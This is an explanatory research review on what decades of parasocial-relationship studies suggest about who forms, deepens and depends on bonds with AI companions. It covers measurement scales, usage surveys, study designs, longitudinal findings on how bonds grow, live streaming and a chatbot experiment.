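# What parasocial relationship research predicts about long-term attachment to AI companions

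## Parasocial relationships, AI companions and the question of transfer

A parasocial relationship is a lasting one-sided bond between a person and a media figure, such as a newsreader, a singer, a character in a series or a video blogger. The person knows the figure well, thinks about them between broadcasts and may feel something close to friendship or love, but the figure does not know that the person exists. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied these bonds since the 1950s and have proposed many predictors of a strong one, including loneliness, anxiety about abandonment, long exposure and a performer who talks directly to the camera.

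Many people now form similar bonds with conversational AI. An AI companion is any conversational AI that someone uses for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support, whether a company sells it for that purpose or it is a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Few studies follow companion users over time, and most of those are short, while the parasocial literature runs to hundreds of papers. Some of its findings about television hosts and celebrities may help predict who will grow strongly attached to a companion, who will come to depend on it and who will come to harm, but we can't assume that all of them will.

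### Intimacy at a distance

The idea of parasocial relationships comes from two American social scientists, Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl. In 1956, as television spread, they noticed that hosts who addressed a mass audience still left individual viewers with a feeling of closeness, which they called "intimacy at a distance". Liebers and Schramm (2023) recount in *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences* that the pair attributed this feeling to an illusion of face-to-face talk, as when a host looks into the lens and wishes the people at home good evening. Horton and Wohl wrote that "reciprocity between the two can only be suggested", a line Reagle quotes in *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*. Schramm explains in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* that the performer's actions reach the viewer, but the viewer's reaction does not reach the performer.

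Two of Horton and Wohl's examples were unusual even for the time. On *Count Sheep*, viewers watched an attractive woman named Nancy Berg put herself to sleep. On the radio show *The Lonesome Gal*, Jean King talked in a sultry voice about her love life and her wishes, and some listeners wrote to propose marriage. Horton and Wohl considered such devotion extreme, but they thought it reasonable for lonely people to look for company this way as long as the bond did not replace their own social lives.

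Horton and Wohl's essay already contains much of today's argument about AI companions. They suggested that a sense of companionship might do people good, but worried that it could replace relationships with other people. They also assumed that broadcasters knew how to cultivate parasocial bonds and did so to raise ratings and sell products. However, they based their theory on programmes and on what a handful of fans had said and done, and they measured nothing. Other researchers took decades to turn their suggestions into testable hypotheses.

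### Interaction, relationship, attachment

Later researchers first had to distinguish parasocial interactions from parasocial relationships. A parasocial interaction is the feeling, during a single exposure, of being in contact with a media figure who is not interacting with you. A parasocial relationship persists between exposures. Boyd, Rocconi and Morrow (2024) explain in *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media* that repeated interactions can build into a relationship. A viewer who feels that a TV host's greeting was meant for her is having a parasocial interaction. If she wonders at work the next day how the host's divorce is going, she has a parasocial relationship.

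Researchers long used "parasocial interaction" and "parasocial relationship" interchangeably, and the questionnaires still reflect this. The best known is the Parasocial Interaction Scale, which Alan Rubin and colleagues published in 1985. Viewers rate how far they agree with 20 statements about a favourite television newscaster, on a five-point scale. Two of the statements are that they miss the newscaster when he or she is ill or on holiday, and that they would like to meet the newscaster in person. Neither has much to do with a single broadcast, and several researchers have concluded that the scale mostly measures relationships, despite its name.

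Tilo Hartmann and Charlotte Goldhoorn's 2011 scale measures only people's experience during viewing. After watching a performer, people rate, for example, whether they felt that the performer was aware of them or reacted to what they said or did. The feeling that the performer reacted is an illusion for a television viewer, but it would be close to accurate for someone typing to a chatbot, which is one reason scholars disagree about whether "parasocial" is the right word for AI.

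Because of this confusion, a paper with "parasocial interaction" in its title may well report on relationships, and anyone using the older findings has to check the scale items to know. *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* (Schramm, Liebers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 281 studies from 2016 to 2020 and found the 1985 scale or its short version in 86 of them. An earlier inventory had counted 95 uses up to 2015.

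Attachment is a narrower kind of bond, in which a person seeks closeness to the other, feels distress at separation, turns to the other for comfort and draws confidence from them. *Characterising the Influence of Parasocial Experience on the Media Figures' Audiences* (Li, Wang and Tan, 2026) places it at the far end of a continuum that starts with interaction and passes through relationship. Of the 59 studies reviewed, 42 dealt with relationships, 20 with interaction and only one with attachment. The review covered only open-access articles from 2019 to 2024, so the true number of attachment studies is surely higher, but the imbalance is hard to dismiss. Parasocial researchers know much more about who forms a bond than about who cannot bear to lose it, yet attachment is what many people worry about in AI companions.

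### How many people use AI companions

Some AI companions are products built for that purpose, such as Replika, which offers each user an artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters. Together with Snapchat's My AI and similar services, they have drawn hundreds of millions of users, according to Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

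Specialist apps nevertheless account for only a small part of people's use of AI for companionship. Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults before a trial began. A third (33%) had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, while 5% had used a system designed for companionship. Younger people were more likely to have sought this kind of contact, and heavy users of AI were eleven times more likely. The participants had agreed to spend a month talking to a chatbot, so they may have been a little keener on AI than the average Briton. Even so, a study or law that covers only companion apps will miss most of this behaviour.

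Figures for American adults are similar. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of online adults have significant emotional or social interactions with AI, and a third of that group, or about 9% of online adults, consider the AI a friend. The pool of potential users is growing quickly, with the share of US adults who use chatbots rising from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

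The numbers for teenagers need more careful reading. The most quoted figure comes from Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media for children, which reported in 2025 that roughly 70% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports Common Sense Media's newer survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17, in which 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. But the question covered chatbots and companions together, so a boy who asks ChatGPT about football scores counts the same as one who confides in it every night. Only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", so infatuation does not seem widespread.

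Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% of them had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% of the Poles. In most countries, the most common rating was middling.

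The figure is a third both for British adults and for young people across 16 countries, but the survey questions differed, so the match is something of a coincidence. The surveys suggest that between a quarter and a third of respondents have used AI for company or support, and that far fewer do so every day. The 70% and 77% figures do not measure how many teenagers are attached to AI.

### Four kinds of evidence

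*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. Determining whether the public is right requires other evidence, and the available kinds differ greatly in what they can establish.

Gallup's one-time survey, which questioned each person once, found that young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, time with chatbots may make people lonelier, or a third factor, such as a move to a new town, may cause both. Gallup's researchers said that their findings could not settle the question. A larger sample would not have helped, because 16,000 responses allow a precise estimate of an association's size but reveal no more about its direction than 160 would. One-time surveys are useful for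 measuring how common something is and among whom, and for finding associations worth studying further.

Most of what we know about parasocial bonds comes from research of this sort. Schramm and colleagues reviewed 281 studies, of which 59% were surveys and 25% were experiments, and they list long-term effects among the main gaps. Where researchers studied individuals, more than half of the samples were mostly or entirely female. Only 3% of the studies looked at adolescents, the group that worries legislators most, and only 11 of the 281 dealt with romantic bonds. This leaves little evidence for predicting what happens to a 15-year-old boy with an AI girlfriend.

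A panel study improves on this by questioning the same people at least twice. Researchers often analyse the answers with a cross-lagged model, which amounts to two equations estimated together:

later companion use = *a* × earlier companion use + *b* × earlier loneliness + error

later loneliness = *c* × earlier loneliness + *d* × earlier companion use + error

The interesting numbers are *b* and *d*. Among people who used a companion equally often in January, *b* is positive if the lonelier ones use it more in March, which means loneliness predicts later use. Among people who were equally lonely in January, *d* is positive if the heavier users are lonelier in March, which means use predicts later loneliness. Both can be positive, in which case loneliness and use may each increase the other.

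This helps establish the order of events, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. A bereavement in December could make someone lonely in January and lead them to start using a chatbot in March. A subtler problem is that someone who has always been shy may score high on both measures in every round, which the simple model can mistake for influence. Newer versions estimate each person's usual level and test whether a rise above it comes before a change in the other measure, but they need at least three rounds of questions. If people turn to their companion on the same night as a bad evening, two questionnaires eight weeks apart may also miss the connection altogether.

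Randomised trials support causal claims more directly than any other design. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the treatment. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, randomly assigned people to chatbots that differed in relationship-seeking behaviour (simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment) and compared the groups over four weeks.

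Researchers can randomise a chatbot's warmth or the topic of conversation, but not a person's age, personality or habitual fear of abandonment, and they can hardly make people chronically lonely. At best, they can check whether a treatment affects lonely people more than others. Evidence about design features can therefore, in principle, become stronger than evidence about users, which is important because so many parasocial predictors are traits of the audience. Trials are also brief and somewhat artificial. Using an assigned chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday is very different from talking every night for two years with a companion one has chosen and named.

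Natural experiments fill part of that gap. In these, an event outside people's control affects some of them at a known time, such as when a service goes down, a company removes a feature or a broadcaster cancels a series. Researchers then compare people before and after, ideally alongside similar people who weren't affected. This lets them study the loss of real attachments that may be years old, which no ethics board would let them create in order to break. But because researchers don't control the change, other things may have happened in the same week, the people affected may differ from the rest, and often no one measured how they felt beforehand. If the only data are posts by users upset enough to write, researchers can tell that distress occurred but can learn very little about how common it was.

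### When a predictor carries over

It is reasonable to expect some transfer from parasocial relationships to AI companions. Horton and Wohl assumed that people respond to performers much as they respond to acquaintances, and Liebers and Schramm describe this similarity as one of the field's key assumptions. A trait that strengthens bonds with both friends and television hosts would probably also affect bonds with chatbots. One reason to doubt transfer is that a companion gives contingent responses, meaning replies that depend on what this particular user has just said or said before, and a television host cannot. Of the 59 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, only one concerned a generative AI chatbot. Because there is too little research connecting the two fields to settle the question in general, the comparison has to be made one predictor at a time.

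A predictor carries over if it has good support in parasocial data and researchers have confirmed it among AI users, preferably by following people over time or by randomising them. Good support means several studies with different samples that point the same way. The preference for panels and trials is there because one-time surveys can repeat each other's errors. If shyness inflates the link between loneliness and fondness for a newscaster, it may inflate the link between loneliness and fondness for a chatbot too, and the same mistake made twice looks like a replication. Four verdicts are possible:

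- The predictor carries over.
- It carries over in changed form: it matters among AI users too, but with a different strength or direction, only for some people, or for a different outcome.
- It does not carry over: researchers looked for it among AI users, in studies able to detect it, and did not find it.
- It is untested: nobody has run a suitable study of AI users, or the existing ones are too small or too short to tell.

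The last two are easy to confuse. A trial with 40 people that finds no effect of loneliness provides little evidence either way, so "untested" is still the accurate label.

For a finding to transfer, the outcome must also match. Most parasocial studies measure the strength of a bond rather than dependence. Dependence means continuing to seek the companion even when it pleases less, brings no benefit or does harm, and a person can be fond of a companion for years without it. If a trait predicts fondness for both a newscaster and a chatbot, that doesn't show that it predicts dependence. The same predictor can also need a different interpretation for companions. Hours of viewing used to depend partly on the broadcaster's schedule, so researchers could treat them as a possible cause of the bond. A companion is available at any hour, and the time someone spends with it may be a cause of attachment,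 a symptom of it, or both.

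## What studies over time show about the growth of parasocial relationships

Parasocial researchers have mostly assumed that a bond with a media figure grows with exposure. This is plausible because people tend to like what they see often (the mere-exposure effect), and people who keep meeting by chance often become friends. People are also more committed to relationships they have put time and effort into, and a viewer who rearranges her evenings around a programme has done so. For friendships between people, Hall estimated in 2019 that a casual friendship takes about 30 hours of contact spread over several weeks, and a close one about 140.

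Nathan Walter and colleagues collect these arguments in *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*. They also cite a 2020 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) in which people who had seen more of a media figure reported a stronger bond. But they concede that the assumption that exposure strengthens the bond rests mainly on logic and correlations. Fondness may also lead people to watch more. To test this, researchers have to follow viewers from their first encounter with a figure, and very few have done so.

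Breves and van Berlo (2025) write in *Causal Dynamics of Parasocial Relationships* that they launched a project in which people encounter the same media figure repeatedly and report on the bond each time because the field relies on one-time surveys and experiments. Walter and colleagues think long-term studies are scarce because they are expensive, many participants drop out, and communication researchers often lack training in the statistics needed to analyze the data. Möri's (2024) discussion of the long-term evidence in *Anytime, anywhere, and with a variety of media characters* relied on just two studies, which had conflicting results.

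### A model in four stages

Theories of how parasocial relationships grow are more developed than the data. Tukachinsky and Stever (2019), in *Theorizing Development of Parasocial Engagement*, adapted Mark Knapp's well-known model of the stages that relationships between people move through as they become closer. They propose that parasocial relationships also move through stages, each with its own goal, its own typical thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and its own causes.

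Suppose a viewer comes across a cook on a television series. In the first stage, initiation, she forms an impression of him. She knows almost nothing about him, but she is curious and compares him with herself, and his looks or skill attract her. According to the model, it helps if he is attractive, fills a large screen and looks straight into the camera. The result is mostly that she pays attention to him, remembers what he does and means to watch again.

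During experimentation, the viewer tries to work out what the media figure is like. She likes guessing how he will react, begins to enjoy his company and looks for him in other programmes. Deeper similarities between them now matter more than superficial ones.

If the relationship reaches the intensification stage, the viewer wants intimacy with the media figure. He feels like a friend, she talks to him in her head, and she rewatches old episodes. Tukachinsky and Stever expect her attachment style to influence this stage, along with how much he discloses about himself, whether he seems to reciprocate, and whether he does something unexpected. He can also persuade her more easily than before.

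In the last stage, integration, the cook becomes part of how she sees herself. Attachment belongs to this stage. She turns to him for comfort, may collect memorabilia, write fan fiction or try to meet him, and judges him less harshly after a scandal. In the model, this stage depends on her personality, her need to establish an identity or make up for something missing, and how satisfying the relationship has been so far. Some bonds never get beyond the level of an acquaintance.

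The model's central prediction is that the relationship changes in kind as well as in strength. A viewer may rate her liking for the cook at four out of five in both the first and tenth weeks, even though she has moved from curiosity to familiarity. Most questionnaires would not detect this change because they average answers about several stages into one number. Walter and colleagues suggest that this is one reason some studies found no growth.

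That explanation may be right, but it means neither result could count against the model, because rising scores would support it and flat scores could be blamed on a crude questionnaire. Only an instrument that can tell the stages apart could show that the model is wrong, and when the handbook appeared in 2023 nobody had yet developed and validated one. Tukachinsky and Stever had offered sample questions for each stage, but Walter and colleagues wonder whether such a long list is practical in a study that repeats it every week.

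In an earlier model, Klimmt and colleagues add that the figure changes too. A selfish heroine may become generous over several seasons and win viewers over, or the writers may push a lead character into the background, which can weaken the bond even if the viewer keeps watching. So there is no strong reason to expect the bond to grow steadily.

### Where the bond grew

The best evidence that parasocial relationships grow over time comes from an experiment by Bradley Bond, a communication researcher at the University of San Diego. Every Monday for ten weeks, heterosexual participants watched an episode of *Queer as Folk*, a drama series about a group of gay friends, and answered questions about their relationships with eight of its characters. Bond mainly wanted to know whether such relationships reduce prejudice, but the answers also showed that they grew over the ten weeks. By the end, participants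 had formed a strong relationship with at least one gay character. Walter and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that repeated exposure causes parasocial relationships to develop.

The experiment is good evidence that bonds can grow when people keep watching, with two reservations. Each viewer had eight characters they might come to like, more than in most other studies. Participants also had an incentive to stay until the end, so some of them probably sat through episodes they would have skipped at home, and the results may not fully reflect how bonds grow among people who are free to stop.

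A smaller study from the University of New Brunswick, *The developmental course of a parasocial relationship* (2020), resembled ordinary viewing more closely. Psychology undergraduates took home a full season of a television programme and reported on their relationship with its lead character during four weeks of viewing and two weeks afterwards. The analysis included 80 of the 98 students recruited. Their bond with the character was already moderately strong after the first exposure. It rose slightly in the following weeks and fell slightly once the season was over, as did their distress at losing contact with the character.

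In the New Brunswick data, students had stronger bonds if they found the character attractive or similar to themselves, or felt more in contact with the character while watching. But there was no evidence that any of these things affected how much the bond changed. Factors that predict who has a strong bond may therefore not predict whose bond will grow, a distinction that one-time surveys miss. This result is suggestive at best, because with 80 people the study could easily have missed a modest difference in growth. Still, most parasocial research identifies predictors of strength, and people often read them as predictors of growth.

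Bond's second study, *Parasocial relationships as functional social alternatives during pandemic-induced social distancing* (2021), followed existing relationships. It surveyed 166 people in four waves during COVID-19 social distancing. The survey ran from 7 April to 7 June 2020, according to *Longitudinal study shows how parasocial relationships changed over time* (Dolan, 2021). Participants named four close friends and four celebrities or fictional characters who felt almost like friends, then reported several times on how close they felt to each and how often they had contact.

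The friendships held steady, although Bond had expected them to weaken. Closeness to the media figures rose, and more so among people whose face-to-face contact had fallen more. This is some support for the idea that people use media figures to make up for missing company. The increase was also larger among people with less anxiety about abandonment, contrary to the stereotype of the clinging fan.

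The cause of the increase is harder to establish. The panel had no comparison group living a normal life, and distancing had begun before the first wave. People may have had more time for television, or the repeated questions may have led them to think about their favourites more than usual. The difference between those who lost more contact and those who lost less suggests compensation, but Bond told Dolan that experiments would be needed to test a related finding, that people who talked to their friends more through screens also felt closer to media figures. The data also cannot show how a bond begins, because everyone started with figures they already cared about.

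### Where it stayed flat

Siegenthaler, Aegerter and Fahr (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study on the Effects of Parasocial Relationships and Breakups*, expected parasocial relationships to grow over time but did not find that they did. They showed overweight adults in Germany five episodes of *The Biggest Loser*, a weight-loss competition show, one a week, each shortened to half an hour. They edited the episodes to focus on a couple, who together had 52% of the screen time in the first four. After the first episode, each participant chose the member of the couple they felt closer to, and they rated their relationship with that person after each of the first four episodes. The couple had to leave the show at the end of the fourth episode.

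The setting seemed likely to strengthen parasocial relationships, because the contestants were ordinary people with the same problem as the viewers, and the editors had kept in scenes of their home life and emotional letters from their children. Yet the average rating hardly moved from about 3.2 on a five-point scale. If there were no real change over time, differences at least this large would still appear about nine times in ten (F = 0.13, p = .915). The week of measurement accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation within people.

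When the researchers sorted viewers by their four ratings, they found two groups that the average had concealed, 70 people with strong bonds and 78 with weak ones. After a single half-hour episode, the groups were a full point apart, at 3.72 and 2.69. Over the next three episodes, the first group rose by 0.18 and the second fell by 0.12. This drift is weak evidence, because the researchers used the same ratings to form the groups. The early gap is more informative because it is more than five times as large as either later change. Whatever separated the two groups had mostly taken effect by the end of the first episode.

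Dropout makes the result less secure. Of the 603 people who completed the first questionnaire, 198 completed all seven, and 149, about a quarter of the original group, remained after data cleaning. Siegenthaler and colleagues point out that viewers who started with a weak bond and might have warmed to the contestants later probably left early. They also note that the contestants never spoke to the audience directly, and that viewers have come to see the show as manipulated. All of this could have held growth back, although 70 people still bonded almost at once.

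A shorter experiment had the same outcome. Forster, Vendemia and colleagues (2023), in *Mixing Parasocial Friendship With Business*, had participants watch a ten-minute YouTube video by the same vlogger on four consecutive days. Walter and colleagues report that the bond did not grow significantly. The vlogger was new to the participants, so the experiment tested a relationship from its beginning, but forty minutes of viewing is a limited test. The researchers suspected that people who liked the vlogger might have grown closer while those who didn't stayed distant, leaving the average unchanged. If so, repeated exposure strengthens existing liking but does little to create it.

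Walter and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile these studies with Bond's ten-week *Queer as Folk* study. Bonds with fictional characters may grow as the story unfolds, while viewers judge real people on first impressions and then largely keep that judgement. Or the studies, at five weeks and four days, may have been too short. Both explanations are plausible, but newer evidence doesn't fit either very well.

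### Equal exposure, unequal bonds

*Parasocial relationships with social media influencers and young women’s body perception* (Breves, Boerman and Liebers, 2022) stated the usual expectation that people who follow the same influencer for several weeks are likely to form a strong one-sided relationship. For *The impact of body-positive and fitspirational influencers on body satisfaction* (2026), Breves, Boerman and colleagues tested what happens by showing participants daily posts by an influencer for three weeks and questioning them four times. One group saw an influencer who encouraged people to accept their bodies, another saw one who promoted exercise and a toned figure, and a control group saw posts unrelated to bodies.

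Only the bond with the body-positive influencer grew significantly. The groups received posts at the same rate, so the number of encounters cannot explain the difference. The content of the posts seems to have mattered more than their frequency. Neither of the handbook's explanations can be the whole answer, because the influencer was presented as a real person rather than a character in a story, and the three weeks were shorter than the five weeks that produced no growth in Germany.

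The control group is a weak comparison because its participants never saw a picture of the influencer, only landscapes and views of Rotterdam, according to the supplementary materials from Breves, Boerman and colleagues. It is therefore unsurprising that they did not grow close to her. The comparison between the two body-focused influencers is fairer, since both groups saw a woman's face and body, and many of the neutral posts and short "stories" in between were nearly the same. The sample shrank from 181 to 112 over the three weeks, a loss of 38%. If people who disliked their assigned influencer left first, the groups may have been less alike at the end than at the start.

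Experiments on binge-watching also hold the amount of exposure constant. Erickson and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch the same three episodes of an unfamiliar series either in one sitting or on different days. Those who watched in one sitting reported a slightly stronger bond, according to Walter and colleagues, which goes against the idea that a relationship needs days or weeks to settle. The opposite result was plausible because people think about characters between episodes. In one study, 60% of participants reported imaginary conversations with a media figure, and those who had them also tended to have stronger bonds. Such thinking may help sustain a relationship even if it doesn't start one.

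Participants in all of these studies were told what to watch, but Möri let people choose for themselves. For two weeks, a browser extension recorded what 94 people in their late teens, twenties and thirties watched on Netflix, and they answered short questionnaires before and after each session. This method, called experience sampling, records people's reactions within minutes, before they have had much time to forget or revise what they felt. After each session, participants could name a character who had mattered to them and rate their relationship with that character. The extension logged 693 sessions, 357 of them usable.

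Participants said that no character had seemed relevant to them in 203 of the sessions, nearly a third of those with a completed questionnaire. Some had been watching documentaries, but the result still shows that a lot of exposure produces no bond.

When participants did name someone, neither the length of the session nor the number of episodes predicted how strong the relationship was. Nor did how intensely they felt they had watched, their reasons for watching, or whether they were doing something else at the same time. Some of these factors did affect how involved people were during the session. For instance, someone who turned on Netflix to escape from daily life became more absorbed in the character that evening. But this added involvement did not come with a closer relationship. About 40% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between viewers. The rest came from differences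 between sessions, including differences in which character people named.

Möri also wanted to test an older theory that contact strengthens the relationship, which then makes the next contact more vivid. This required people who had named the same character more than once. Only 32 had, over 120 sessions, and most of these person-character pairs had just two encounters, so the statistical model could not produce a trustworthy answer. A separate study by Bonus and colleagues, which Möri cites, found that viewers' bonds with film heroes and villains strengthened over time, but it did not measure what happened during viewing. These studies therefore leave open whether repeated contact builds a relationship.

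These findings weaken the assumption that more exposure strengthens a parasocial relationship. Some exposure is necessary, and more of it sometimes accompanies growth. But viewers given the same amount form very different bonds, and those who choose their own amount do not feel closer after a longer evening of viewing. The correlation in the meta-analysis may exist in large part because viewers who are already fond of someone watch more.

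### What to expect over time

The safest prediction is that a new bond will form quickly and then change slowly. In both the New Brunswick and the German data, the first meeting largely determined how strong the relationship would be. If AI companions work the same way, a user's feelings after the first few conversations should predict the strength of the bond a month later better than the hours spent together in between. The average user's attachment should change little, and any increase should depend on what the companion is like and whether the user took to it at the start.

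Bond's panel supports the prediction that people already attached to a figure should grow closer to it when they see less of their friends, though they won't necessarily care less about those friends. When contact with the figure stops, the New Brunswick study suggests that attachment declines gently over the first two weeks. However, the students in that study had known the character for a month, through a series they had been given to watch.

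The people in these studies had very little contact compared with what a friendship takes. The German viewers had seen two hours of *The Biggest Loser* when they last rated the relationship, and the vlogger's audience had seen forty minutes. Hall's figure for even a casual friendship was 30 hours. Four weeks of five-to-ten-minute weekday chats with an assigned chatbot add up to a similarly small amount, between 100 and 200 minutes. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night reaches Hall's 30 hours in 15 days.

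The longest study with a stated length lasted ten weeks, so predictions about the second year of a relationship need other evidence. These studies also share the field's shortage of research on adolescents. The New Brunswick viewers were undergraduates, Möri's were aged 18 to 38, and the German participants were aged 20 to 55.

These studies also show little about the people who matter most for questions about harm. Many report only an average for the whole group, and the others ended with between 80 and 166 participants. Suppose that one viewer in fifty eventually reaches the stage at which a media figure becomes a source of comfort and part of who they are. A sample of 150 would contain about three such viewers, assuming none had dropped out, and three people are too few to show how they reached that stage or how long it took.

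## What changes when the other party answers

If a viewer imagines confiding in a television cook about her divorce, the next episode will be the same as if she hadn't. If she tells an AI companion, it will reply about the divorce, and a week later it may ask how the hearing went. This allows a feedback loop that is impossible with a television character, in which the user discloses something, feels understood by the reply and discloses more, and the companion draws on what she has told it.

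If each exchange brings the user a little closer to the AI companion, the bond should keep growing with use. That would contradict the prediction, based on television audiences, that a new bond forms quickly and then changes slowly.

### Which steps researchers have measured

People seem willing to take the first step, which is to disclose something about themselves. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) reviews earlier studies suggesting that people disclose more to a computer when the exchange feels responsive, and that they may feel less at risk of being judged than they would with a person. The second step is a reply that depends on what the person said, and anyone can check that a chatbot gives one.

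Experiments also suggest that users feel understood. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, describes experiments that he and his colleagues ran. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, and "feeling heard" explained the relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill did. But the outcome was loneliness, so these experiments don't show that feeling heard deepens the bond.

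The evidence that users then disclose more is less direct. Several studies in Namvarpour and colleagues' review found that when a chatbot discloses emotions, users disclose more deeply in return and trust it more. But users may reciprocate out of politeness, without feeling understood. As for the last step, studies of memory have found that when a chatbot recalls personal details, it can increase familiarity and further disclosure.

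Most of the links have some support individually, but it is an inference that they form a loop that strengthens with every round. The process could just as well level off, because a user who has told her companion everything has less left to confide. Namvarpour and colleagues offer "perceived reciprocity" as a way to study the process and do not claim that it causes attachment by itself. They call for studies that follow adolescents over time to test whether it predicts later attachment or dependence.

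For their own evidence, they began with 895,600 Reddit posts from 260 communities, used a language model to pick out those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, and analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. They conclude that a companion feels like someone who responds when it answers in the moment, keeps a shared past, and seems to have a personality of its own. A character in a novel may have a rich personality but cannot answer, while ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, could answer but had no lasting identity or history with the user.

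When the companion forgot things, some of the Reddit users wrote biographies for it, corrected its mistakes and copied old conversations into new accounts. Some people evidently value a shared past enough to work for it. These passages can't show how many do, because the researchers had instructed the model to look for dependence, distress and difficulty stopping.

### Live streaming, where the figure sometimes answers

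Live streaming falls between television and AI companions. Viewers type comments and can donate money, and the streamer occasionally reads out a comment and replies. The psychologist Rachel Kowert explains in *Academic Ramblings* (2021) that viewers' relationships with streamers are not one-way in the classic sense. According to Spiegeloog, Kowert and Daniel call them "one-and-a-half" sided relationships, marked by some potential for reciprocal communication, a strong sense of community and intense emotional involvement.

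How often a streamer replies to a particular viewer depends partly on audience size, and a streamer who answers the chat all evening may never reply to that viewer. Above a certain audience size, communication becomes mostly one-way, according to *A Systematic Review of Literature on User Behavior in Video Game Live Streaming*. The streamer also learns much less about viewers than they learn about the streamer, because the streamer sends sound and pictures while viewers send only text, according to *Why does Gen Z watch virtual streaming VTube anime videos*. In a survey of 84 Twitch viewers for *Live Streams on Twitch Help Viewers Cope With Difficult Periods in Life*, 74% reported a lot of or constant interaction between the streamer and the audience, but only 32% felt a strong personal connection to the streamer.

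If being answered strengthens a bond, live-stream viewers who receive more replies should feel closer to the streamer. Lee, Sun and Rojas (2024) examined this in *Parasocial relationships with live streamers*, using surveys of 392 South Koreans and 336 Americans who watch live streams. Respondents rated how often they watched, commented and donated, and how often the streamer reacted to their comments, on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (frequently). With watching, commenting, donating and demographics held constant, each extra point for reactions was associated with a bond 0.09 points stronger in South Korea and 0.13 points stronger in the United States. When Lee and colleagues also controlled for how similar viewers thought the streamer's attitudes were to their own, the figures fell to 0.08 and 0.06, and the American one was no longer statistically significant.

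Viewers' own comments predicted the bond better than the streamer's replies did, at 0.13 per point in South Korea and 0.17 in the United States. Watching more often also predicted it better than replies did, at 0.14 and 0.19. Perceived similarity was a strong predictor in both countries. At face value, talking to the streamer matters more than being answered, which fits poorly with the view that replies build the bond.

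There is good reason to be cautious about concluding that commenting or getting replies makes viewers fonder of a streamer. People who never comment can't receive a reply, so the effects of the two are hard to separate statistically. Fondness may lead people to comment rather than the other way round. An occasional line from a streamer also gives viewers very little direct response to what they say.

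Streamers' characteristics seem to matter more than their interactions with viewers. *Predictors of parasocial interaction and relationships in live streaming* (McLaughlin and Wohn, 2021) compared the streamer's characteristics with the viewer's characteristics and behaviour. The streamer's characteristics were the most important predictors of both the feeling of contact during a stream and the lasting bond. Research on celebrities who use social media suggests the same. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which self-disclosure on X was associated with stronger bonds.

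Similarity and exposure therefore still predict the bond when a figure occasionally replies, so there is a fair chance they also predict attachment to AI companions. But a companion replies to every message, which is far more often than any streamer does.

### A generic chatbot and people's own companions

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied people who already had such a partner. For *How AI Companionship Develops*, they first surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.ai, and asked for chat records or a screenshot to verify this. The questions covered how users saw the companion, how strong their parasocial experience was, how much they engaged with and confided in it, and how attached and dependent they had become.

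Perceived agency was one of three measures that stood out when the researchers considered everything together. It is how far users credited the companion with abilities such as planning, remembering and thinking. Users who saw more agency scored higher on the 1985 Parasocial Interaction Scale. Users with higher scores were more engaged, and more engaged users were more attached and more dependent.

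The survey is weaker evidence for this sequence than it may appear. Hwang and colleagues tested 840 such chains, and all were statistically significant except those involving the emotional tone of what users disclosed. The most likely explanation for so many significant results is that people who are fond of their companion rate it highly on every measure. About half of the chains lost significance when the researchers swapped the two middle steps, which they read as partial support for their order. But they surveyed people only once, so they couldn't observe which step came first.

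The second study followed people over time as they talked once a week to Study Bot, a plain chatbot the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It was instructed to listen, respond and keep its answers short, and it had no avatar or invented personality. From the second session on, it received the user's earlier conversations as context. Of the original respondents, 110 talked to it in the first week and 84 were still doing so in the fourth.

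The table shows how many points higher people's own companions scored than Study Bot on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the AI was aware of the user | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Parasocial Interaction Scale | 0.56* | 1.01* | 0.92* | 0.64* |
| Perceived agency | 0.15 | 0.55* | 0.33* | 0.27 |
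| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70* | 0.58* | 0.28 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79* | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96* | 1.01* | 0.80* | 0.54* |

Hwang and colleagues report that people's perceptions of Study Bot began to converge on their perceptions of their own companions in the third week, and conclude that as few as four sessions can produce the kind of relationship users have with their own companions. The gaps narrowed after the second week, but in the fourth week most were about as wide as in the first, so the ratings mainly recovered from a dip. Study Bot still scored well below people's own companions on the Parasocial Interaction Scale and on how irreplaceable it seemed.

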